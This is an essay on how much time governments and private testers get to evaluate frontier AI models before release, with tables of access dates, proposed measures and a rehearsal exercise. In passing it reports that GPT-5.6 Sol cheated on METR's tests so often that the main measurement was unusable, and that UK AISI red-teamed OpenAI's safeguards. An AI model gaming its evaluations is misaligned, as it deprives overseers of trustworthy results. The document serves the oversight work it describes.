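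Counting to the first release, on 25 March, gives zero days of notice. A developer could claim several weeks by counting to a later "full" release instead. The earlier date is the right one because attackers could use the model from then, whatever Google called the release.

Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The article appeared on 29 August, more than five months after the launch. With a public list of access dates, the lawmakers could have raised the issue in April.

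### What private testers received

Private organisations also test models before release, and some publish their testing dates. The table uses miclchen's collection and METR's own reports. SecureBio works on biological risks.

| Model | Tester | Access or testing time | Days from first access to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, Sep 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week | Not disclosed |
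| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | 7 |
| o3 and o4-mini, Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | Not disclosed | 12 |
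| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Jun 2026 | METR | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The five known intervals have a median of 12 days. If testing and reporting took 18 days, only GPT-5's 28-day interval would have left a government any time afterwards. The remaining ten days would have been enough for a ministers' letter, which took eight.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

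METR's dates partly support that account. It had GPT-4.5 for seven days but worked on o3 for at least 15. In July, three months after the newspaper's report, it received GPT-5 four weeks before the launch. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the extra access had helped it do a more meaningful evaluation than with past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR's testing time at OpenAI rose from about a week to three weeks, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

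Private testers' access is only a rough guide to government access, because a developer negotiates separately with each tester. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) noted in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that UK AISI and Apollo both had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5, UK AISI probably had more access than METR. It had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards since May, and Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes access to versions that did not refuse requests and to the safety monitor's reasoning. In September 2026, METR had more access than UK AISI. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, while UK AISI reportedly did not get the model before launch.

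*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a different kind of private access, in which a METR evaluator worked inside Anthropic for three weeks. This kind of access can reveal how a company monitors its own models, but the length of the visit should not go into a table of days before a launch.

The number of days is also a poor measure of what a tester accomplished. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second one two days later. It gave no formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol but still did not consider its main measurement robust, because the model cheated so often.

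### Who sets the dates

Developers usually decide when access begins. Governments have intervened a few times in 2026, as when the White House asked companies to hold models back from UK AISI, but no institute is known to have set the start date for its own access.

People at OpenAI told the Financial Times that the company wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Charnock and colleagues give another reason to keep access short, which is that someone inside the company has to look after the testers throughout their access.

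Product schedules also affect how much notice testers get. Anthropic acknowledged giving testers of Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice" and in effect thanked them for a "very rapid turnaround", according to the system card as quoted by miclchen. The company's own staff may feel the same pressure, since its system card for Opus 4.6 has a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure.

Counting days of access can miss the problems that late checkpoints cause. METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released on 19 November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

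This window can reasonably be measured from three starting points. Launch came 15 days after the first checkpoint, 12 days after the final checkpoint, and seven days after the bug warning. METR had only two days between that warning and its draft. Except for findings explicitly about the early checkpoint, all the results in its report date from after the warning.

Testers can sometimes get more time by asking. METR and Redwood, another safety organisation, planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI but got six days, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits so the testers could fix limitations in their draft. Nothing suggests that developers would be less willing to give a government institute more time, but the institute has to ask early enough for the developer to move a launch.

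Governments could ask for the standard published in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes at least 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Charnock and colleagues argue that longer access reduces both kinds of error because testers can design tests for the particular model, repeat them and find their own mistakes. Of the dated windows above, only METR's access to GPT-5 and perhaps the US government's access to GPT-5.6 reached 28 days.

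### Six measures of a channel

A government can judge its early-access channel by six figures, each of which an unwary or embarrassed official could distort.

| Measure | How to work it out | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Major launches tested before first release, divided by all major launches | Leaving awkward launches off the list |
| Median days | The middle testing window, with 0 for launches without access | An early, weak checkpoint that starts the count |
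| Released versions | Launches where the institute tested the released version beforehand, divided by all major launches | Changes to tools or safeguards after the test |
| Days to minister | From the first confirmed alarming run to the minister's copy | Calling a result preliminary for too long |
| Dangers missed | Dangers that anyone finds within 90 days of release and the institute had not reported | Not looking after release |
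| False alarms | Warnings to ministers that repeat tests do not support | Counting real dangers that defenders fixed in time |

Coverage depends heavily on which launches count. UK AISI certainly or probably had early access to 11 of the 15 models in the first table and had none to two. Whether it had early access to the other two, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, is not public, so its coverage is between 73% and 87%. Adding the three models that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September 2026, which it reportedly did not get, lowers the range to between 61% and 72%. The table also leaves out Meta, xAI and Microsoft. A government should choose its list of major launches by a fixed rule, such as including every model that beats its developer's previous best on agreed tests, rather than by which models its institute happened to see.

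Nobody outside CAISI can work out how many model launches its evaluations covered. NIST announced in May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, but did not name the models. One model can also go through several evaluations, so the number of launches covered could be much smaller than 40.

No one can estimate the share of released versions either. The answer is "no" for four of the fifteen launches and unclear or undisclosed for the other eleven, so the share could be anywhere from 0% to 73%.

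Missed dangers and false alarms are the hardest to count, and they matter most. The institute may report few missed dangers only because it stopped looking on launch day. To count them fairly, it has to test the model again after release and follow what outside researchers find. It should also record why it missed each danger, since a ministry would fix a lack of access very differently from a badly designed test.

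To identify false alarms, officials should check whether a second test confirmed the ability, because that result does not depend on what defenders did after the warning. The lack of an attack does not show that a warning was false, since the warning may have prevented one by leading hospitals to patch their systems.

### Three launches scored

The next table compares three of the better-documented launches against a pass mark for each measure. The 28-day mark comes from the European code, and the two-day mark for telling a minister comes from the reporting rule suggested earlier.

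| Pass mark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested before first release | Fail | Pass | Probably a pass |
| At least 28 days of access | Fail, 0 days | Fail, 11 days | Unknown |
| Released version tested beforehand | Fail | Unknown | Unknown |
| Minister told within two days | Nothing to tell before launch | Unknown | Unknown |
| No danger missed | Unknown | Unknown | Fail, through a change of version |
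| No false alarm | Pass, as there was no warning | Unknown | Pass, as later tests confirmed the ability |

Gemini 2.5 Pro passes the false-alarm measure only because the institute had nothing to raise an alarm about. A government that reported only this measure could make the worst channel look the most reliable.

Opus 4.5 is the only one of the three with enough dates to calculate the notice received. UK AISI got access 11 days before launch and tested for eight days. With four more days for reporting, ministers would have heard the result one day after launch. A phone call at the end of testing would have reached them about three days before launch, enough time to ask the developer for a fix but not to warn anyone else.

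For Mythos Preview, the missed danger was that the later checkpoint was better at attacking networks. The institute itself discovered this about five weeks after the announcement.

### What a government should publish

A parliament could do this scoring every year if the government published one short record for each major launch. The middle column shows how much of that record already exists for Opus 4.5.

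| Entry | Claude Opus 4.5 and UK AISI | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First release to anyone outside the developer | 24 November 2025 | Ends the count of days |
| First working access | 13 November | Starts the count of days |
| Access to the version released | Not disclosed | Shows whether an early checkpoint padded the count |
| End of testing | About 20 November | Shows how long the tests took |
| First report to a minister | Not disclosed | Measures the delay inside government |
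| Dangers found later | Not disclosed | Shows what the tests missed |
| Access refused or delayed, and by whom | Not disclosed | Explains the gaps |

The British government refuses to comment on models being tested. This makes sense before a launch, when a comment could reveal a company's plans, but much less sense a month later, when everybody knows the model exists. Publishing the date of the first report to a minister would not reveal anything sensitive either, as long as the institute reports on every model, including those in which it finds nothing.

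Anthropic has published its own dates, and OpenAI approved METR's day-by-day log of Codex-Max. Developers might still object that short windows would embarrass them, and under a voluntary system they could respond by granting less access. If they do object, the government could publish yearly medians and give each company's figures to a committee in private. It should not let developers approve the record. METR warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block some of its conclusions, and that the public should not treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

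Publication dates cannot replace these records because they can make tests seem to have come too late. The developers had the two institutes' findings before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were released, but the institutes published their results 28 days after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after that of o1.

METR's public list of model evaluations labels each one as either a partnership with the developer or work done without company involvement. Three of the fifteen entries had no company involvement, and all three are on Chinese models. As an easy first step, UK AISI could add a similar label, and the date of first access, to the evaluations it already lists on its website.

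### Rehearse with a past launch

Officials can test their warning channel with an exercise, without waiting for a dangerous model. METR's log of Codex-Max makes a good script because it includes the kinds of surprises that happen in real launches. METR judged that model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor, so the organizers need to invent an alarm. They should keep the launch date from the participants until it comes up in the script.

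| Date in the script | What the players receive | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | An early checkpoint | Start the tests and name the person who will call the minister |
| 7 November | A second checkpoint | Decide which tests to repeat |
| 10 November | Invented: the early checkpoint took over a simulated network. The developer plans to launch on 19 November. | Decide whether to tell the minister now |
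| 11 November | The developer confirms that the second checkpoint is final | Decide on a public letter, which takes eight days |
| 12 November | A bug may have affected the results | Correct or stand by the warning, and repeat the tests |
| 14 November | The draft report is due | Send it to the developer and the minister |
| 19 November | Launch | Stop the clock |

If a letter takes eight days, the minister has to approve it by 11 November for it to go out by launch day. On the morning of 12 November, the institute learns that its tests may have been faulty. Players who approved the letter will then have to decide whether to stop it, and those who waited for certainty will have missed the deadline. A good first report would have told the minister that the result came from an early checkpoint and might change.

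An observer should record when each message arrives and when somebody acts on it. Running the script in real time, including weekends, would show delays that would not appear in a one-day exercise, for example if a minister's office does not open its secure mail on Saturdays. A second run with a false alarm would test whether officials can withdraw a warning as quickly as they sent it.

The testers also need a rehearsal. The institute can give a team eight days to test an older model whose abilities it has since measured thoroughly, then compare the team's report with those measurements. Staff who worked on the original tests should not take part. Repeating the exercise with several models, some dangerous for their time and some not, would give an estimate of how often eight days of testing misses a danger or reports one that doesn't exist. The institute could then repeat it with 28 days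 and tell ministers how much the extra time improves the results before they ask developers for it.
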